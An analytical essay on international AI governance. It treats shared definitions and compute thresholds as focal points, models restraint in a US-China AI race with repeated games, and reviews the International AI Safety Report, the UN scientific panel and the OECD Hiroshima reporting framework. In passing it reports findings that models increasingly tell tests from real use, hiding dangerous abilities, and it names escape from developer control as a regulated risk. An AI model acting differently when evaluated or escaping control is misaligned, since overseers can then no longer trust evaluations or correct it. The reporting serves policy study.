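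Krasner's evidence came from communications. States formed no regime for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth by satellite, where power was lopsided and they disagreed about basic principles. They did create regimes for allocating radio frequencies and for telecommunications, where no state could decide alone who got what. But the principles and rules of those regimes changed as power shifted.

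Power is easy to add to the game. If A can announce X first and make it irreversible, B's best reply is X, and A gets its payoff of 3. If A can instead take more than 3 points of market access from B whenever B picks Y, X is better for B whatever A does. A later observer would see two governments content with a common standard and might not notice that A had chosen it for both.

The two accounts are compatible, and Garrett and Weingast expected focal points to matter most where the options differ little in who benefits and the parties are about equally strong. But if expectations explain the outcome, governments should copy a convenient text even when its author couldn't punish them for refusing, whereas if power explains it, they should adopt the text of whoever controls the largest market.

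### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest success among the possible shared reference points for AI. Its 2019 principles described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The US Congress used nearly the same words in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. That April, the European Commission's draft AI Act instead defined AI as software built with any of a list of techniques. At about the same time, Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* described a common definition drawing on the work of the OECD's expert group as feasible and partly under way.

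In November 2023 the OECD revised its text to cover implicit objectives and generated content. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, dropped the Commission's list and closely followed the revised OECD wording. The Council of Europe convention also followed that wording closely, and California used a shorter version in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI. The EU explained in the AI Act's preamble that close alignment with international organisations makes convergence easier. A functional explanation needs this kind of evidence, a change in the text together with a recorded reason for it.

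The OECD could not have punished the EU for refusing its definition, so expectations explain this case better than power does. But the stakes were also low, because each law decides separately which AI systems to regulate and how strictly. The EU and the United States can share a definition and still disagree about the rules that use it. China is not an OECD member, and its 2023 rules on generative AI define their own, narrower term.

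### "Frontier AI" and severe risk

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China endorsed, used "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The word has since entered American law. California's SB 53 is titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as "frontier-AI" legislation.

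It is harder to credit the summit with spreading the term "frontier", because four AI companies had already named their industry body the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The concept has also spread further than the term. The EU calls its regulated category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but it too identifies these models by comparison with the most advanced ones.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 offered a more ambitious reference point. Governments there agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would count as severe, and companies promised to set their own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Because each developer writes its own list, there is no common threshold.

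American lawmakers have gotten closer to a shared number. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The AI company Anthropic pitched Congress a draft bill with the same figures in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft covers biological weapons, models that escape their developer's control, and cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice covers these too, along with other weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. The EU and American texts therefore broadly share the same types of danger, but the casualty figure is American. Nothing ties that figure to the Seoul summit, and SB 1047, a Californian bill introduced three months before the summit, already defined critical harm by mass casualties and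 a sum of money.

### Two names for one dialogue

The United States and China do not even share a name for the dialogue they agreed on during Xi's state visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", but the term does not appear in the official Chinese list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

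The difference in terms may cause few problems. Each government also names its own country first in its own text, an old diplomatic custom that confuses nobody. As long as officials on both sides read "SI" as "AI", the two texts describe the same dialogue.

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The White House text sets up a channel for "SI incidents", and an official who read "SI" in that sense could conclude that the channel does not cover an ordinary AI agent breaking into a bank. A shared definition of an incident would remove the ambiguity, but Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the text has none. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, which still leaves each side to decide what threatens it. The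 administration seems unlikely to ask an international body to settle the definition. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### Ten to the twenty-fifth or ten to the twenty-sixth

Lawmakers have also coordinated, to some extent, on a figure for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (usually abbreviated FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a figure written as a power of ten reads the same in any language. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) together describe most of the uses below.

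| Date | Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order on AI | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| January 2025 | US AI Diffusion Framework, on exports | 10²⁶ | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Law |
| March 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Law |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Law |
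| 2026 | Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Draft in the House of Representatives |

The higher threshold is still in use, although the order that introduced it is no longer in force. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for it, and no model on the market had reached it as of October 2023. New York's legislature added a $100 million floor on computing costs and a clause on distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, but later replaced both with California's language. Legislators who keep choosing an arbitrary number because others chose it are behaving much as Schelling would expect.

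But California, New York and Illinois are parts of one country, and the same companies lobby all three. EU and US lawmakers have settled on the same unit, the number of operations used in training, but not on the same threshold. EU law presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, unless its developer shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models. California law does not class the same model as a frontier model. China is even further from a shared threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reported only that China might be considering similar measures.

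A small change to the coordination game explains why nobody has hurried to close the gap. The table gave a mismatch a payoff of 0, but a company can obey both laws by following the stricter one, so two different thresholds are an inconvenience rather than a disaster. Suppose each side gets 2.2 from a mismatch. If B adopts A's rule, A gets 3 by keeping its own rule and 2.2 by switching to B's. If B keeps its own rule, A gets 2.2 by keeping its own and 2 by switching. A therefore keeps its own rule whatever B does, and B does the same for the same reason. Together they get 4.4 points, although either common rule would give them 5.

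Anthropic has since proposed the lower number in a draft US bill, and the reaction supports Krasner. The bill would classify models above 10²⁵ FLOPs as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would burden smaller developers and so favour well-funded laboratories, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. He put today's leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. The losers here would be companies rather than states, but the dispute is still about who bears the burden of a common rule.

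### Whether the number can last

Sacks's comparison may already be out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the threshold that three American states use to define frontier models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

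Training compute was a better guide to a model's ability when developers spent nearly all of it on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. More compute then meant a larger model, more data and usually more ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, developers now also gain capability from distillation, from data that other models generate, and from later training in reasoning, and rules often don't count the compute used for these methods.

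Training also becomes more efficient, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned when the first laws were new. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later. That is below both the European and American thresholds.

The threshold can also cover too many models. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025, and the Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models would then cover many ordinary ones and still miss some efficient, dangerous ones.

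A numerical threshold works as a focal point because everyone knows it and expects it to stay the same, so states have to coordinate again each time legislators update it. The EU has made updates easier by letting the Commission amend the threshold without a new law, whereas California requires only an annual reassessment. The alternative is a relative definition, such as one covering models that match the most advanced ones. This never goes out of date, but regulators can disagree about whether a given model meets it, and a fixed number is meant to prevent that disagreement.

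Companies have begun to look for a replacement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the search for shared measures but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that laboratories also lack a common scale, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A limit of 1.5 at OpenAI would mean something different at Anthropic. The two companies would first have to choose a common test text, and each would have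 reason to prefer one that its own models predict poorly.

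## How repeated dealings make promises worth keeping

Governments have a reason to break a promise to hold back on AI, unlike an agreement on a common report format. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make the promise worth keeping even without a court to enforce it. If two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly, a state that cheats today may lose the other's restraint in every later round. Whether that loss outweighs the gain from cheating depends on how much those later rounds count today, which is called the shadow of the future.

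### The condition for cooperation

In the earlier example, a state gets *T* = 5 for racing alone, *R* = 3 if both hold back and *P* = 1 if both race. A point in the next round is worth *d* points now, where *d*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose both states follow grim trigger, a harsh rule under which each state holds back until the other races, then races forever.

If both keep their promise, each gets 3 every period, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*). A cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when *R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying through by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

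*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government with a *d* of 0.9 would get 30 points from restraint and 14 from cheating, so it keeps its promise. A government with a *d* of 0.4 would get 5 points from restraint and about 5.7 from cheating, so it cheats.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two states that each expect the other to race will race at any value of *d*, because a state that holds back alone only hurts itself. The folk theorem in game theory generalises this result. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises the theorem as saying that repetition can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating well enough. The paper treats whether AI development meets these conditions as an open hypothesis.

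### Slow detection

The calculation so far applies when the victim notices cheating after one period. If noticing takes *k* periods, the cheat collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the same algebra gives *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5. If each period is a quarter and detection takes a year, *k* is 4 and *d* has to be at least about 0.84.

The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition in continuous time and noted that the state with the smaller share of a bargain is the one most tempted to break it. Suppose the two states split the 6 points from mutual restraint 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 3. The state with 2 now needs *d*ᵏ to reach (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75, so with a year's lag its *d* has to be at least 0.93. It will accept a more unequal deal, though, if it would suffer badly without any agreement.

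### A race that one side might win

A government may also believe that one side will win the AI race outright, ending the game because the loser could no longer retaliate. If the chance of this happening in each period is *h*, then *d* is the ordinary time discount multiplied by 1 − *h*, the chance that the game continues. With quarterly periods, a time discount of 0.98 and a 20% chance each quarter that one side wins, *d* is 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784. Its square is 0.61 and its cube is 0.48, so cooperation holds only if each side detects cheating within two quarters.

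These numbers are illustrative, and 20% is high because it implies a 59% chance of a decisive end within a year. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, act here as a discount on future cooperation. The table holds the time discount at 0.98 and varies how soon a government expects the end.

| Even odds of a decisive end within | Chance each quarter | *d* | Longest lag that sustains cooperation |
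|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.7% | 0.97 | 25 quarters |
| 10 years | 1.7% | 0.96 | 18 quarters |
| 2 years | 8.3% | 0.90 | 6 quarters |
| 1 year | 15.9% | 0.82 | 3 quarters |
| About 9 months | 20% | 0.78 | 2 quarters |
| 3 months | 50% | 0.49 | None |

The top row roughly matches a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Many people now expect this within a decade. Even a decade leaves a lot of room for cooperation, and treating the arrival of such systems as one country's victory requires a further assumption.

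The table makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it is, because it assumes that cheating doesn't affect who wins. Suppose victory is worth 100 points and each side normally has a 10% chance of winning in a given quarter. If racing alone raises the cheat's chance to 15%, at the other side's expense, the temptation grows from 5 to 10. The condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78. With *d* at 0.784, cooperation barely survives if detection takes one quarter and fails if it takes two.

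### Adding a shared disaster

The basic game also leaves out the possibility that a race ends badly for everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm is "pacing" when it keeps level with safety research. Each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, so a firm that cheats can build a lead in secret.

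If the risk is low, no threat of a future race can sustain pacing. If it is intermediate, the threat can sustain pacing only when the lag between building a model and deploying it is below some maximum. If it is high, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm that cheats also endangers itself. With the growth and discount values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant level of risk, raising that risk by a fifth (from 0.75 to 0.9) more than doubles the longest lag that pacing can survive. Impatience favours racing, as in the simpler game. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-maximising firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

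Looking further ahead can reveal a common interest that isn't apparent in a single round. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely get 2 each per round, while two who both develop it safely get 1 each. Judged one round at a time, there is no dilemma, and both should want the race. But each unsafe round adds to a player's risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore better once the accumulated risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%, which a government that thinks only about the next quarter might not notice.

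### How institutions lengthen the shadow

In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Keohane listed four factors that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when they change course. Better information and quicker feedback reduce *k*. Longer horizons raise *d*, and regular stakes ensure that no single round matters enough for a state to sacrifice all the others for it.

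Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the introduction to the same collection, explains why regular stakes are the hard condition to meet. States nearly always expect to go on dealing with one another, but a game only counts as repeated if each round leaves the options and payoffs for the next largely unchanged. Annual military budgets come close to this. A surprise attack that could disarm the other side doesn't, because there may be no comparable next round. Negotiating over routine safety tests resembles the budget case, while the situation of governments that fear a sprint to a decisive AI system is closer to the surprise attack.

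Institutions can make a situation more like the budget game by dividing a large bargain into steps. Oye's example is a sale of a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion, which is safer as a series of deliveries and payments. For AI, suppose two governments agree to share research on safeguards, and each loses 10 by contributing and gains 15 from the other's contribution. If they exchange everything at once, a government that takes without giving ends up with 15 instead of 5. If they make ten equal exchanges instead, a government that cheats on the first saves only 1 and forfeits a gain of 0.5 from each of the other nine, or 4.5 in total.

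The last steps are still a problem, because at the ninth exchange cheating saves 1 and forfeits only 0.5. A partner who foresees this may stop cooperating earlier, and in theory such reasoning can undo cooperation all the way back to the first exchange. Oye thinks this matters little in practice, because governments rarely know which round will be the last. A review cycle helps preserve that uncertainty. If each review of old commitments also opens talks on new ones, a government that cheats always puts future agreements at risk.

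Governments can also tie a one-off issue to a continuing relationship, which Oye calls issue linkage. The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, so either government could respond to a breach of an AI agreement with a tariff. But a quarrel over trade could also interrupt the talks on AI.

### What carries over between AI meetings

Velasco and colleagues credit the early AI summits' achievements partly to their regular schedule. But the gaps between summits have grown, from about six months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to nine before Paris and a year before New Delhi. If governments confront one another about broken promises only at summits, a breach just after a summit can now go unanswered for four quarters instead of two. In the basic game, this longer delay raises the required *d* from 0.71 to 0.84.

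Some work has carried over. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley gave later summits a common document, and the Network reused methods from one round of testing exercises to the next. Other work lapsed. In Seoul, governments wanted proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for discussion before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration set no thresholds. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second before the administration in Washington changed.

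The UN has the firmest schedule of meetings, because the General Assembly mandated its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which doesn't depend on a country volunteering to host. Wang and Chen (2026) report in *International Community Calls for an Inclusive AI Governance System*, a Chinese-language article for Xinhua, that the first dialogue ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026 and the second is due in New York in May 2027. A panel of 40 independent experts had spent three months on a report that informed the Geneva discussion. Participants called for moving from abstract ethics to implementation, but that gives delegates in New York little to check.

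Scheduling another meeting matters only if a government that breaks its promises stands to lose something by then. The Network does best in this respect, because a member that stopped contributing could lose access to its partners' graders, translations and code. That is enough to protect cooperation on testing, but it is a small penalty for a state tempted to try to win an AI race.

### Belief in a decisive lead

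Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence would give its owners a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) say that the case for racing depends on this assumption. Some officials in Washington share this belief. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whether a state does better by racing or pausing depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage and the gap in capability.

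Other analysts expect leads to be brief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because followers can learn from the leader's models, and a well-resourced rival might steal them. Slow progress in robotics could also keep a leader from quickly turning better software into weapons. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

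If they are right, a state that discovers it was cheated can recover and retaliate, as the repeated game requires. Cutting the chance of a decisive end from 20% to 5% a quarter would raise *d* to 0.93 and let cooperation survive a lag of nine quarters. But governments act on what they believe, so the argument that a state can catch up helps only if governments come to accept it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. There is also a security risk, since some of the leaks that let a rival catch up could help criminals too.

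### Elections and the pace of progress

Changes of government also shorten the shadow of the future. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 lasted 15 months, until a new president revoked it. Oye expected leaders in their final term to discount the future more than leaders who might be re-elected. Trump cannot run again, while Xi faces no term limit. The handover in Washington also has a known date, January 2029, unlike a breakthrough in AI. If Beijing expected the next president to drop an agreement, it would have less reason to keep its side in late 2028. This risk would be smaller for an agreement that the next administration also found useful.

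How much a state could gain by cheating before it is caught also depends on how fast AI improves. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If one state stood still while another kept up this pace in secret, the second would have models that handle tasks 1.8 times as long after one quarter and 3.2 times as long after two. The tasks are mostly software work, so these figures suggest the size of the advantage but don't translate directly into military power.

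But fast progress can also lengthen the shadow of the future. If every payoff grows, including the benefit of mutual restraint, the future becomes more valuable relative to the present. If all the payoffs in the basic game grow by 10% a quarter, the effective *d* rises from 0.784 to 0.86, and cooperation can survive a lag of four quarters instead of two. Rapid progress threatens cooperation mainly because it might make one side's lead decisive, or let a cheat gain more before anyone notices.

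### Fearon's objection

The argument so far assumes that a longer shadow of the future helps states cooperate. Fearon objected that states have to agree on terms before they can keep them, and that patience makes agreement harder because patient states have more reason to hold out for better terms in a deal that will last. The repeated prisoner's dilemma misses this problem because it begins after the bargaining is over.

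In his model, two states choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each waits for the other to concede, and both lose by waiting. Once they agree, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. A patient state has more reason to hold out because it values the future years of better terms more. It also loses less by waiting, since an agreement next year is worth almost as much to it as one today.

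In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 to a state each year, the worse deal 0, and no agreement −5. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, the model's least efficient equilibrium has an average delay of one year and a 63% chance of agreement within that year. The same formula gives an average delay of two years at a discount rate of 5%, and five years at 2%.

In the AI example, a quarterly time discount of 0.98 alone produces an average delay of about 15 months before agreement. Adding a 20% quarterly chance of a decisive end cuts that delay to five weeks. Fear of such an end makes promises hard to keep, but it would also lead governments to agree quickly if they still expected the agreement to hold.

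If they don't expect that, Fearon predicts that they will skip serious bargaining. They may discuss how monitoring could work, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. This is a plausible explanation for the broad AI declarations. The prediction also means that a summit without arguments about cheating isn't evidence that cheating would be easy to prevent, because governments may have avoided the commitments they would have been tempted to break.

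Fearon's historical evidence includes the Kennedy Round of trade talks, in which negotiators made their key concessions only in May 1967, as the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. He also cites US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely and that American bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms, whereas Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get. A government that seems to want an AI race may likewise only be waiting for a better offer.

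The objection has limits, most of which Fearon acknowledges. His model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can often agree on something in between. When they can, and each side knows what the other wants, standard models predict immediate agreement. Delay is possible again if governments hide how much they need a deal, because they may hold out to prove that they can do without one. Fearon also couldn't measure leaders' patience directly, so he compared agreements by how long states expected them to last. Border disputes, which are meant to be settled permanently, often drag on for years, while governments tend to settle short-term matters such as currency interventions quickly.

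He suggests studying regimes as forums for bargaining as well as means of enforcing agreements. Past agreements can provide focal points, and a government may concede more readily if it would otherwise be blamed for damaging the whole regime. Neither effect is likely to be strong yet for AI, where few agreements have a history like the trade regime's.

For AI, the objection applies most clearly to a permanent cap on training compute, because a cap that preserved today's lead would favour the leader for as long as it lasted. A two-year cap with a review would leave less to fight over, but each side would have less reason to comply as the end approached unless it expected a renewal. In talks among many countries, a state can be discouraged from holding out by the risk that the others will go ahead without it. That risk puts little pressure on the United States or China, because an agreement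 to slow the race would be worth little if either stayed out.

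## Shared assessments of AI risk and public reporting by companies

A government that wants to negotiate over AI doesn't know what its rivals are doing or how dangerous the technology is. Inspectors or spies could find out what the rivals are doing, but they couldn't learn much about the danger, because the rivals don't know either. International institutions have tried to reduce uncertainty about the danger by commissioning scientific assessments and asking companies to publish how they handle risk.

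### When a common assessment changes what states want

Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state that races adds a probability *p* of a disaster in which both states would lose 100 points. Let *x* = 100*p* be the expected loss to each state from one state's racing.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −*x*, 5 − *x* |
| A races | 5 − *x*, −*x* | 1 − 2*x*, 1 − 2*x* |

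Whatever B does, A is still better off racing if *x* is below 1 and better off holding back if *x* is above 2. In the second case, the race ends without inspectors or fines. An assessment that convinced both governments that *p* was 3% rather than 0.5% would therefore do more than any enforcement scheme. It would have to convince both, because if it convinced only A, A would hold back and B would race.

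If *x* is between 1 and 2, each state wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. If an assessment raised both governments' estimate of *p* from 0.5% to 1.5%, they would agree about the danger but disagree about which of them should stop, and more research wouldn't settle that disagreement.

The political scientist James Morrow separated these two obstacles in *Modeling the Forms of International Cooperation* (1994). States have an information problem when they don't know which joint policy would work best and each holds evidence that the other lacks. They have a distribution problem when they prefer different policies. Morrow's main result was that solving one problem makes the other worse, because a state with a favourite policy has a reason to slant the evidence it shares.

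As a simplified example, take the earlier game about report formats, where A got 3 if both sides used format X and 2 if both used Y. Suppose one of the formats would also prevent accidents, which is worth *v* to each state, and A's private evidence makes it 70% sure that the safer format is Y. By moving from X to Y, A would gain an expected 0.7*v* − 0.3*v*, or 0.4*v*, in safety but lose 1 in convenience. If B will follow whatever A reports, A has a reason to report its evidence honestly only if *v* is above 2.5. B can work this out too, and will discount A's evidence when the safety benefit looks small.

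Independent scientists help because they have less of a stake in the answer than governments do, but they can't remove the governments' own stakes. For example, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in July 2026 that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15% (The Next Web, 2026). Both governments could accept these figures and still disagree about a cap on computing power, because freezing the current shares would suit the United States far better than China.

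### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. According to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 writers produce the text and outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of that panel. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

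Any member of the panel may object to a sentence in the AI report, but none can block it, because the writers have full discretion over the content and adopt comments "where appropriate". A government that dislikes the report can therefore say that it never agreed to the text. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and lets governments weaken the text, but they can't easily disown it afterwards.

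The writers found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The writers judged that current systems couldn't yet escape human control, though their relevant abilities were improving. They also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This last finding also affects the Network's joint tests and the companies' own safety reports, since both rely on such testing.

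Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, and AI is improving so fast that an annual report soon goes out of date. To try to keep up, they published two interim updates between the first edition and the second.

China nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition. The United States did not back that edition, although the 2025 one had listed the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to support the final version. They gave no public reason. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the text, so the report draws on what American companies know even without Washington's endorsement. No Chinese AI company reviewed it, although two senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

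### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their terms run until February 2029. They serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence but have no power to regulate, according to UN News (2026).

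Governments appointed the panel's members through the UN General Assembly, which approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The 40 members then wrote the report themselves, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The panel has a broader mandate than Bengio's writers because nearly every state belongs to the General Assembly, although the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, opposed the appointments.

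In the report, the panel also warns that companies conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, and it calls for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, according to *AI explained*, a summary by UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", a phrase Bengio and colleagues had used in February. Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof.

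The two reports share the phrase because Bengio worked on both. He co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. But the two projects have divided the subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel.

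There is little evidence so far that either assessment has changed a policy. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents Bengio's report as information to support policymaking, but doesn't link it to any decision. There is more evidence in California, where the expert group that advised the governor on frontier AI cited the first edition in its June 2025 report, and the opening findings of SB 53 refer to that group's recommendations. But legislators might well have written much the same law anyway, since the similar SB 1047 was older than the first edition. The UN report is only five months old, so it is too early to expect laws based on it.

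### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Scientific panels have to rely on published evidence, but companies hold much of the information the panels would like to have. In its 2023 Hiroshima code, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to monitor how organisations apply the code.

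The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe. The sections covered:

- how an organisation identifies and tests for risks
- how it manages them and secures its systems
- what it tells users about capabilities and limits
- who is responsible when something goes wrong
- how people can tell that content came from an AI
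- what safety research it funds
- how its work benefits society

The OECD publishes each report with its date and country. Its list of 19 November 2026 gives these totals:

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

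Participation seems to depend on which government is promoting the framework. Japan started the Hiroshima process and supplied the most reports in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and went from no reports to ten. The G7 wrote its code for developers of advanced AI, but the OECD has deliberately opened the framework to organisations that only use it. The new participants include the Paris transport operator RATP, and a Korean preparatory school has reported in both years.

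Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both years. Meta, xAI and France's Mistral AI haven't reported. No Chinese company has either, and none is eligible. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation, and China meets none of these conditions. Bogen and colleagues note that the rule also excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

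The OECD launched a simpler second version in May 2026, and OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. About 20 of them had a report listed by 19 November. Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini and Mistral AI were among those that did not. Anthropic reported although it was not among the organisations named as having pledged. Organisations can still submit reports for the OECD's next analysis, because the OECD has moved the cut-off from September 2026 to January 2027.

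### What the answers are worth

The OECD's staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't assess whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An organisation can lose its listing if its information is inaccurate or it acts against what it reported, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem.

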